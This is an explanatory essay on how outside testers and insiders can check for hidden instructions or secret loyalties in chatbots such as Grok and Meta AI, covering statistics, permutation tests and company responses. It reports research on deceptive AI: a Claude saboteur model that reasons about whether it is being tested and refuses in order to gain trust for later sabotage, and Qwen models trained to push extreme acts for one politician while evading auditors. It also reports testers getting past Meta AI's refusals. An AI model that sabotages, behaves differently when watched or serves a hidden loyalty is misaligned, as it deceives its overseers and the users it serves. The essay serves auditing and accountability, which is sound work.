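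Testers did much better when the models made no attempt to hide. Anthropic's researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at the company, and one of the company's auditors tried to tell them from two harmless versions (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations. The auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours.

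The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but the averages hid them because the harmless versions also misbehaved in various ways. The auditor found these examples by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Outside testers who publish only an average, such as a chatbot's overall political lean, could miss a rare but blatant violation for the same reason.

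### Secret loyalties

A company's leader could gain more from a chatbot that secretly served him than from one that praised him in public. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a model might covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. They call this a secret loyalty, and argue that secret loyalties to the heads of institutions would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

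Lamerton and Roger gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, in three sizes, a narrow loyalty to one politician to see whether auditors could find it. They trained the models to encourage extreme acts, such as violence or sabotage, that would benefit the politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations, and almost never when the conversation concerned a different politician or the user lacked such views.

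The auditors used five fixed black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilling. When they did not know which politician the model was loyal to, they found nothing, even if they knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. When they knew the politician, the highest detection rate for any technique on any model was 17% (5 of 30 answers). Across the three main models, they detected the loyalty in 21 of 450 answers.

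An automated agent that held longer conversations did no better without the politician's name. When Lamerton and Roger gave it both the name and the activating condition, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But the smallest Qwen model, with no such training, gave answers that looked loyal 70% of the time, so a provocative enough conversation can apparently make an ordinary model look loyal.

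Testers can deal with this by substituting other names. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed tests on one model with four other politicians, the detection rate was 18% for the actual beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others. This comparison is only practical for a tester with a short list of suspects. Checking 200 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Among 10,000 pairs, some would also look suspicious by chance. An insider's tip could shorten the list considerably.

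Both the models and the samples were small. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in the agent's conversations than in the researchers' own, so auditors may have missed it partly because the training worked only in a narrow range of situations. A company that wanted to influence millions of ordinary users would need a rule that took effect much more often, which would make it easier to find. Narrow loyalties are worrying mainly where a few conversations could do great harm.

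Someone inside the company could also check the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how suspicious samples of that data looked. In a mixture where about 3% of the examples taught the loyalty, one of the three samples with the highest rating was one of those examples. That would be enough to prompt an investigation, but outsiders rarely see a commercial chatbot's training data.

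### What silence proves

If a rule shows in a fraction *p* of queries, each query misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with silence, the tester sets this equal to 0.05 and takes logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The earlier estimate for Grok's replies about South Africa used this rule of thumb. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a tester would get *n* clean answers in a row less than 5% of the time.

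A tester who sends 3,000 queries and sees no sign of a hidden rule can say with 95% confidence that the rule shows up in less than 0.1% of such queries. That would be reassuring about a rule meant to affect everyday answers. But if a rule took effect once in a million queries, 3,000 queries would have only a 0.3% chance of revealing it. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about three million.

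The public sends far more queries than any tester. If a chatbot answered 100 million questions a day, a rule that affected one answer in a million would affect about 100 a day. Users would probably notice if those answers abruptly brought up South African politics. They would be much less likely to notice a slightly kinder description of a politician, because a user who sees one such answer has nothing to compare it with.

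The formula has the same limitation because it assumes the tester recognizes the behavior when it appears. If the tester recognizes only half the instances, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Some rules never produce a recognizable instance. If a rule raised the share of answers favoring one side from 50% to 55%, no single answer would reveal it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 0.05 threshold, a tester would need roughly 1,560 answers with the rule and as many without it, but an outsider usually can't get answers without the rule.

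A more serious problem is that the bound applies only to queries like the ones the tester sent. In the experiment by Lamerton and Roger, auditors who did not know the politician's name collected 3,150 answers from seven trained models and detected the loyalty in none of them. Taken at face value, this result would put the rate below about 0.1%. But in conversations that met the right conditions, the same models showed the loyalty between 55.5% and 77% of the time. The auditors had sampled each prompt three times, so the answers weren't fully independent, but that explains very little of the gap. The main reason is that their prompts weren't the kind that triggered the loyalty.

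### Why a rule can escape the test

The simplest reason for such a mismatch is a narrow trigger. A rule about one obscure lawsuit may take effect every time someone mentions the case and never otherwise. One question about the lawsuit might reveal the rule even if a million general questions about politics would not. Tools that generate their own topics, like the crawler that looks for refusals, test a wider range of subjects but can still miss a trigger that depends on a date or an exact phrase.

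Some rules may apply only to certain users. If a rule covered one account in 10,000 and a tester used five accounts chosen at random, there would be a 99.95% chance that it covered none of them. Asking more questions from the same accounts wouldn't help, because *n* for this kind of rule is the number of accounts, and 3,000 queries from one account count as a single observation. The testers in *AuditBench* could claim to be any user, but a real operator may know a user's location, subscription and history, which a tester can't change by claiming to be someone else.

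The company may also have removed the rule before the test. xAI said the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were live for 16 hours. A single test at a random moment that month would have had about a 2% chance of falling within those hours. xAI removed the misinformation line of February 2025 soon after users published it, so anyone who first tested Grok in March would not have found it. A clean result covers only the period of the test, which may not be typical if the company knows when auditors are coming.

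A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In one conversation that Treutlein and colleagues published, an employee demanded that Claude release a model without authorization. In its reasoning, the saboteur mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, considered whether the request was real or a test, and noted that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. The auditors could read this reasoning, but someone who saw only the final answer would have seen a model following security policy.

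That model had no training in how to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues leave for future work the study of saboteurs that reliably recognize tests. It is therefore uncertain how often deployed chatbots would change their behavior in this way. Testers can reduce the risk by making their questions resemble ordinary use, or by studying answers a chatbot has already given real users. Bobek and colleagues collected such answers from Grok's posts, but most other chatbots have no public record of their answers.

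## Testing an insider's allegation from outside

An insider can save testers much searching by telling them where to look. Someone who has seen a hidden instruction may remember its wording, the date it took effect, what triggers it, which users it covers and what answers it should produce. Outsiders can check each of these details against the chatbot's answers without seeing the instruction.

### Turning an allegation into predictions

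If a former employee says only that a company "made its chatbot biased", nobody can really test the claim, because almost any slanted answer would seem to confirm it. Suppose instead that the employee says the company added a line to its app's system prompt on June 3. When users in the United States ask about a certain lawsuit against the company, the line directs the chatbot to call the case "largely procedural" and to mention that similar suits have failed. This invented allegation makes several predictions:

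- Answers about the lawsuit should contain "largely procedural" far more often than phrases with much the same meaning, such as "mostly technical".
- The phrase should appear from June 3 onwards but not before.
- Answers about a similar lawsuit against a competitor should not contain it.
- American accounts should get it in the app, while foreign accounts and requests through the API should not.
- The same answers should mention that similar suits have failed.

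Any of these predictions could be wrong. If the API also produced the phrase, the employee would probably be mistaken about where the instruction is but could still be right that it exists. If the chatbot described the competitor's lawsuit the same way, that might just be how it talks about lawsuits.

A tester who knows the trigger needs only a few questions. If questions about the lawsuit produce the phrase half the time, the probability that it appears in at least one of five answers is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

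An insider who can supply a conversation that sets off the hidden behavior is very valuable, but one who knows only who benefits may be of little help. Lamerton and Roger trained three of their secretly loyal models on data that consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. When auditors knew which politician benefited, but not what activated the loyalty, they detected it in only 2 of 450 answers from these models. Yet the models showed it in 55.5% to 64.5% of conversations that met all the conditions for activating it.

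To check the start date, testers need answers from before it. If an insider warns them before a change, they can record a baseline with the border inputs described earlier, for which two tokens are almost tied. They can find these inputs with a simple method from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, which sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services in the study. After the date the insider named, the testers resend the same inputs.

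A change on that date could still be a coincidence. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found suspected changes that work out to roughly one per endpoint every 600 days. At that rate, a change on one particular day would be good evidence for the allegation. But companies probably edit the prompts of consumer apps much more often, as xAI did several times in three days in July 2025, so a matching date would be much weaker evidence for those apps.

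### Comparing the chatbot with the alleged prompt

An insider may have a copy of the whole system prompt. Levin and colleagues developed a test for this situation in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), though they were thinking of companies that suspect someone has stolen their prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, set out the procedure and adapt it to look for ideological steering. Applied to an insider's copy, it has five steps:

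1. Ask the public chatbot each of *n* questions *k* times. Then load the alleged prompt into a reference copy of the same model and ask it the same questions *k* times each.
2. Use software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Average the lists from the chatbot to get μ₁ and those from the reference copy to get μ₂.
3. Calculate the similarity of the two averages, *s* = cos(μ₁, μ₂).
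4. For each question, mix the 2*k* answers together and deal them at random into two groups of *k*. Recalculate the averages and their similarity, and repeat this shuffle many times.
5. Count the shuffles in which the similarity was as low as *s* or lower. Their share of all the shuffles is the *p*-value.

This is a permutation test. If the chatbot uses the alleged prompt, it shouldn't matter which group an answer came from, so the original groups should be about as similar as the shuffled ones. If they are less similar than nearly all the shuffled groups (*p* < 0.05), the tester concludes that the prompts differ.

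This test needs enough answers to work. With one question and three answers from each side, there are only 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups. Swapping the groups doesn't change their similarity, so even the most extreme result has a *p*-value of about 0.1 and can't count as significant. Ten answers from each side can be divided in 184,756 ways, which allows much smaller *p*-values.

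Kröger and Barkett tried the test on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They compared answers under pairs of prompts that were either identical or differed by an added religious or political outlook. Across all their experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 changes (2.2%) and raised a false alarm for 5 of 196 unchanged prompts (2.6%).

In one experiment, the added text gave the model a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention that belief. The test used questions about politics in general, not the theory, but still missed only 1 of 186 changes. This is encouraging for a tester who knows an instruction's general subject but not its exact trigger.

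The test got all 50 Grok comparisons right, but this is less impressive than it looks because the 37 with a changed prompt all used the same edit, which gave Grok a conservative Christian worldview. An edit like that probably affects answers to many questions, while a line about one lawsuit might change almost none of them.

The test can show that an alleged prompt is wrong, but not that it is right. When it finds no difference, the verdict is "insufficient evidence", which is also what a tester gets by collecting too few answers.

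The test may also reject a truthful insider's account. Kröger and Barkett cite Levin and colleagues, who report that even typing errors in a prompt can produce a detectable shift. Someone who remembers what a line meant but not its exact wording could easily fail. Someone with a perfect copy could also fail if the company's software adds the date or the user's location to the prompt.

A fairer approach would compare the public chatbot with two reference copies, one with the company's published prompt and one with the same prompt plus the alleged line, to see which it resembles more. The tester should first compare the two copies with each other. If their answers to the chosen questions are indistinguishable, comparing them with the public chatbot can't support or undermine the allegation, and the tester needs better questions.

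Both approaches require the same model that the company is running, which is hard to guarantee even when anyone can download the weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released. Answers from 11 of the endpoints followed a different distribution. A tester using one of those 11 could attribute a difference to a hidden prompt when it came from, say, compressing the model to save money. Checking the model first reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the paper's recommended test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with about ten samples per question.

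The weights of ChatGPT and Claude aren't public, so a tester would have to use the API as the reference. Wang and colleagues found that the app and the API can differ even when the API is given a circulated copy of the app's prompt, so the tester again needs neutral questions for comparison.

Kröger and Barkett could not include the altered Grok prompt of May 2025 because xAI never published it. An xAI employee with a copy could have made the test possible, at least while the company still offered the same version of Grok through its API.

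### What a match is worth

Even if the chatbot does what the insider predicted, an unintended association learned in training might be the cause, so the tester has to weigh at least three explanations. The numbers in the table are invented. Each explanation's prior probability is multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, and the results are scaled to total 100%.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the behavior | After seeing the behavior | Chance that the insider's date and wording match | After the match |
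|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10% | 0.9 | 40% | 0.8 | 92% |
| Unintended association | 20% | 0.6 | 54% | 0.05 | 8% |
| No real effect | 70% | 0.02 | 6% | 0.01 | 0.2% |

For the first update, the three products are 0.09, 0.12 and 0.014, which add up to 0.224, so the probability of an instruction is 0.09/0.224, or about 40%. Seeing the behavior nearly rules out there being no real effect. But an unintended association is still more likely than an instruction, because it was more likely to begin with and explains the behavior fairly well.

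An exact match with the date and wording the insider gave raises the probability of an instruction from 40% to 92%. The table assumes that such a match is 16 times as probable if there is an instruction as if there is only an association (0.8 against 0.05). The probability stays below 100% partly because a lucky guess could also produce a match.

The figure of 0.05 holds only if the insider could not have got the date and wording from public posts. If users had already shared dozens of odd answers, anyone could note when they began, pick out the repeated phrase and make up an instruction to fit. If this raises the chance of a match under an unintended association to 0.6, the probability of an instruction falls from 92% to about 50%, even though the match is still perfect.

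An insider's allegation could be based on the chatbot's public answers, so it matters when the insider first described the instruction, and to whom. An email sent to a lawyer before the first viral screenshot is far stronger evidence than an interview given a week after it. Details the public couldn't have known are also stronger evidence. If the insider names a trigger that nobody has tried, and it works, the insider can't have learned of it from the public answers.

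A tester can also overrate a match by ignoring failed predictions. Suppose an insider makes ten separate claims, each with a 5% chance of matching if there is only an unintended association. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the tester reports only the claim that matched, the probability of an instruction should be about 59%, not 92%.

### Keeping the test honest

The simplest way for a tester to avoid changing predictions to fit the results is to write them all down before asking the chatbot anything, along with the questions, the number of repeats, the scoring rules and the results that would count as a failure. Publishing this plan would warn the company, so the tester can instead publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the file that lets others confirm later that the plan hasn't changed. The tester should publish only one hash, since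 someone who published hashes of ten plans could later reveal only the plan that succeeded.

Testers should save complete conversations, not just the odd answers, and record the time, the account's country and subscription, the app version and the model name shown on the screen. They should do this before contacting the company, which may fix the behavior as soon as it hears about it.

A second team should repeat the test from its own accounts, using the same questions but without knowing the answers the insider expects. The insider shouldn't run either test. People should also check any scoring by an AI judge. Lamerton and Roger compared their AI judge with human labels on 50 conversations and found five disagreements. In all five, the judge falsely detected loyalty, so a tester who relied on it would tend to overstate the evidence for the allegation.

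Testers can estimate how often the behavior occurs without the instruction by testing models that nobody accuses of having it, and by replacing the alleged beneficiary's name with others. The substitute names should include both allies and opponents, because a tester who compared the beneficiary only with a close ally might see little difference and wrongly dismiss the allegation. Lamerton and Roger trained one model without the examples that teach it to ignore other politicians, and it showed the same loyalty in 19% of conversations about them, mostly for those from a similar political camp.

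A good test can endanger the insider. If only four people saw a line, publicly testing its exact wording shows the company that one of them talked. Testing the trigger and the expected answers first may give enough evidence without revealing that anyone remembers the text.

### Meta's chatbots and its internal rules

Reporters followed roughly this path with Meta. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), employees in several departments had warned that the company's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with minors. The newspaper heard about these warnings from people familiar with them, then spent several months holding hundreds of test conversations, using accounts of different ages.

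When the tests began in January, Meta's main chatbot, Meta AI, engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. The chatbot often refused or changed the subject at first, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

One employee had described nearly the same thing in an internal note, which warned that "within a few prompts, the AI will violate its rules" even if the user claimed to be 13. The conversations confirmed this specific, testable claim, but the Journal does not indicate whether its reporters had the note before they started, so it may not count as a prediction made in advance.

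Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman described the scenario as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, the company also said that over 30 days, sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18.

Meta reasonably objected that reporters who push a chatbot towards a forbidden subject can't tell how often ordinary teenagers get there. But the employees had warned that the chatbots could have such conversations with minors, and a low rate doesn't refute that. By Meta's own count, the behavior occurred in one response in 5,000. That may be an undercount, because it depends on what Meta classified as sexual and on teenagers having registered with their true ages.

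Meta still changed its products so that accounts registered to minors could no longer get sexual role-play from Meta AI. In later tests, however, the chatbot still often allowed it when users said they were underage but their accounts were not registered to minors.

The conversations could not show whether anyone at Meta had approved this behavior. The Journal's sources said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had pushed for looser limits, and that the company had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards.

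In August 2025 Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behavior for the Meta staff and contractors who built and trained the company's chatbots. Reuters' report, carried by Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), found that the standards allowed romantic or sensual conversations with a child. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

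Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that three departments approved the document, although the people who approved it may not have read every example in its 200 pages.

The document supports only part of the Journal's findings. It allowed romantic talk with children but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Stone also said Meta's policies banned sexual role-play between adults and minors, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. The romantic conversations therefore followed a written rule. The explicit ones may have come from poor enforcement or from the exception the Journal's sources described.

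More evidence about Zuckerberg's role came from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general filed against Meta in 2023 over the safety of its platforms. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that the attorney general won a dispute in November 2025 to include chatbot records, which Meta had argued would be "entirely infeasible" to produce so late. According to internal documents from the case described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

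In March 2026 a jury found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, and the company was ordered to pay $375 million (Fortune, 2026). The claims covered misleading statements about safety, child exploitation and addictive design across Meta's apps, so the jury did not decide who set the chatbots' rules.

### xAI's guidance for its tutors

Meta's standards were guidance for the people who build and train a chatbot, and such guidance can shape answers without appearing in any system prompt. CBS News explains that developers write manuals of this kind for human reviewers or AI systems, which use them to evaluate a chatbot's answers and improve it. In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* described similar guidance at xAI, where "tutors" rate Grok's answers. The article drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and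 former employees, whose identities it confirmed.

The training document told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It listed subjects that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them, including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism. It also gave sample questions with good and bad answers. If a user asked whether white people can be affected by racism, the answer was supposed to be "a hard yes". If a user asked whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would do more harm, Grok was supposed to answer that misgendering can be hurtful but that the scale of harm is very different.

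Four workers thought this training heavily favored right-wing beliefs, and one said they were training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". But under the document's instructions, tutors also had to prioritize unbiased answers, and a worker with experience elsewhere in the industry did not find the focus on politics unusual. xAI did not respond to Business Insider's questions.

An outsider could turn this guidance into tests more easily than most allegations, because it includes the expected answers. Some of those answers are nearly useless as tests. Most chatbots would presumably agree that a nuclear war is worse than misgendering, so a tester would learn nothing about Grok's training from its agreement. The rule about subjects to avoid is more promising. A tester could ask several chatbots about housing, schools and policing without mentioning race, then count how often each one brings up racism.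 If Grok raised racism much less often than the others, even when tested through the API with a neutral prompt, the guidance would be a plausible cause.

The tester should also write new questions on the same subjects, because a model might have memorized the approved answer to a sample question without learning any general rule.

Even authentic guidance shows only what a company asked its tutors to reward. The month the article appeared, Grok 3 was naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, so training had not reliably produced answers its owner would like. Business Insider also reports no instruction to reward praise of Musk. The document would support an allegation that xAI trained Grok against "woke" answers, but it would be very weak evidence that the company trained it to flatter Musk.

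### Checking the company's explanation

When an allegation becomes public, companies tend to answer that the behavior was a bug, that an employee acted alone or that users manipulated the chatbot. All three do happen, and a company can fail to notice even a widespread problem that it didn't intend. In 2025, for instance, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

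Outsiders can partly test whether a bug is to blame. A bug should usually damage answers on many subjects, and there is no reason to expect it to favor one person or one side of a lawsuit. If the chatbot's arithmetic and translations are fine and only its answers about the lawsuit have changed, a bug is much less likely. The company could settle the question with its deployment history, which should show what engineers changed when the behavior began, and with the code that fixed it. If the fix was to delete a sentence about the lawsuit, an instruction caused the behavior.

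Outside tests can't show whether an employee acted alone, as xAI claimed about the misinformation line in February 2025 and, less explicitly, about the "unauthorized modification" that May. The history of the prompt file would show whose account made the edit, when, and whether anyone approved it. If a manager approved it, the employee didn't act alone, but a missing approval wouldn't settle the question, because an executive can ask for a change in a private message or in person. Investigators would also need the messages from the days before the edit, an interview with the employee, and a record of when managers learned about the change and how long they left it in place.

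If the company blames users for the chatbot's behavior, as with Grok's praise of Musk, the complete conversations and a random sample of earlier ones would settle the question. Companies hold both, but a count by an independent researcher would be more convincing than a company percentage that nobody else can check.

Testing Meta's reply that its written rules were "erroneous" requires different records. The document's version history would show who added the passages and how long they stayed. The training examples and contractors' ratings would show whether anyone had applied the passages. Meta declined Reuters' request for the updated policy document.

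### When the test finds nothing

A null result can be strong evidence against a specific claim. If the insider says that questions about the lawsuit trigger the phrase half the time, and 20 such questions never trigger it, the claim is almost certainly wrong for the accounts tested that day. If the claim were true, the chance of that result would be about one in a million.

A test that finds no sign of the alleged instruction still leaves some chance that it existed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a real instruction would be out of the tester's reach, because the company had already removed it or because it didn't cover the tester's accounts. Someone who thought the allegation 50% likely before the test should still think it about 17% likely afterwards. Sending 20,000 questions instead of 20 would hardly lower that figure. Testing from other types of account might lower it, and so might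 checking answers saved during the period the insider described.

The company may also recognize the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that providers can detect the unusual questions some audits rely on and evade those audits. It proposes sending realistic questions, one request each, so that there is no pattern to notice. Someone testing an allegation can similarly spread the questions over many accounts and mix them with ordinary ones.

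Finding no sign of the alleged instruction means little if the questions would not have exposed it. To check this, the tester can add the alleged line to a reference copy of the model and ask it the same questions. Suppose the line tells the model to use a certain phrase. If the reference copy uses the phrase in half its answers and the public chatbot never does, that is evidence against the allegation. If neither uses it, the model may be ignoring the line, or the insider may have the wording wrong.

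An insider can be wrong without lying. The employee in the invented case may have seen a draft the company never used, or an experiment that reached only a few users. After a failed test, the insider may add that the line applied only to paying subscribers. That may well be true, but it is a new claim, so the tester should record it and collect new answers to test it instead of searching the old ones for support.

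### Systems used only inside a company

None of these tests work on a chatbot that only a company's own staff use, because outsiders can't send it questions, record a baseline or look through its past answers. An employee's allegation about it may be as detailed as one about a public chatbot, with a date, a trigger and an exact phrase, but only people with access can check it.

Testing the company's public chatbot is a poor substitute for testing the internal system, which may have a different prompt or different weights. A company that wanted to hide an instruction could also remove it before releasing the model. Finding the alleged behavior in the public version would therefore support the insider's allegation, but failing to find it would leave the allegation about as credible as before.

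The closest thing to independent replication would be for a second employee to ask the internal system the same questions from another account, without knowing what the first had seen. Employees could also save conversations or check the training data for examples of the alleged behavior, though this may put their jobs at risk. A court or regulator could demand the records, as New Mexico's attorney general did with Meta's chatbots, but someone would first have to tell it that the system existed.
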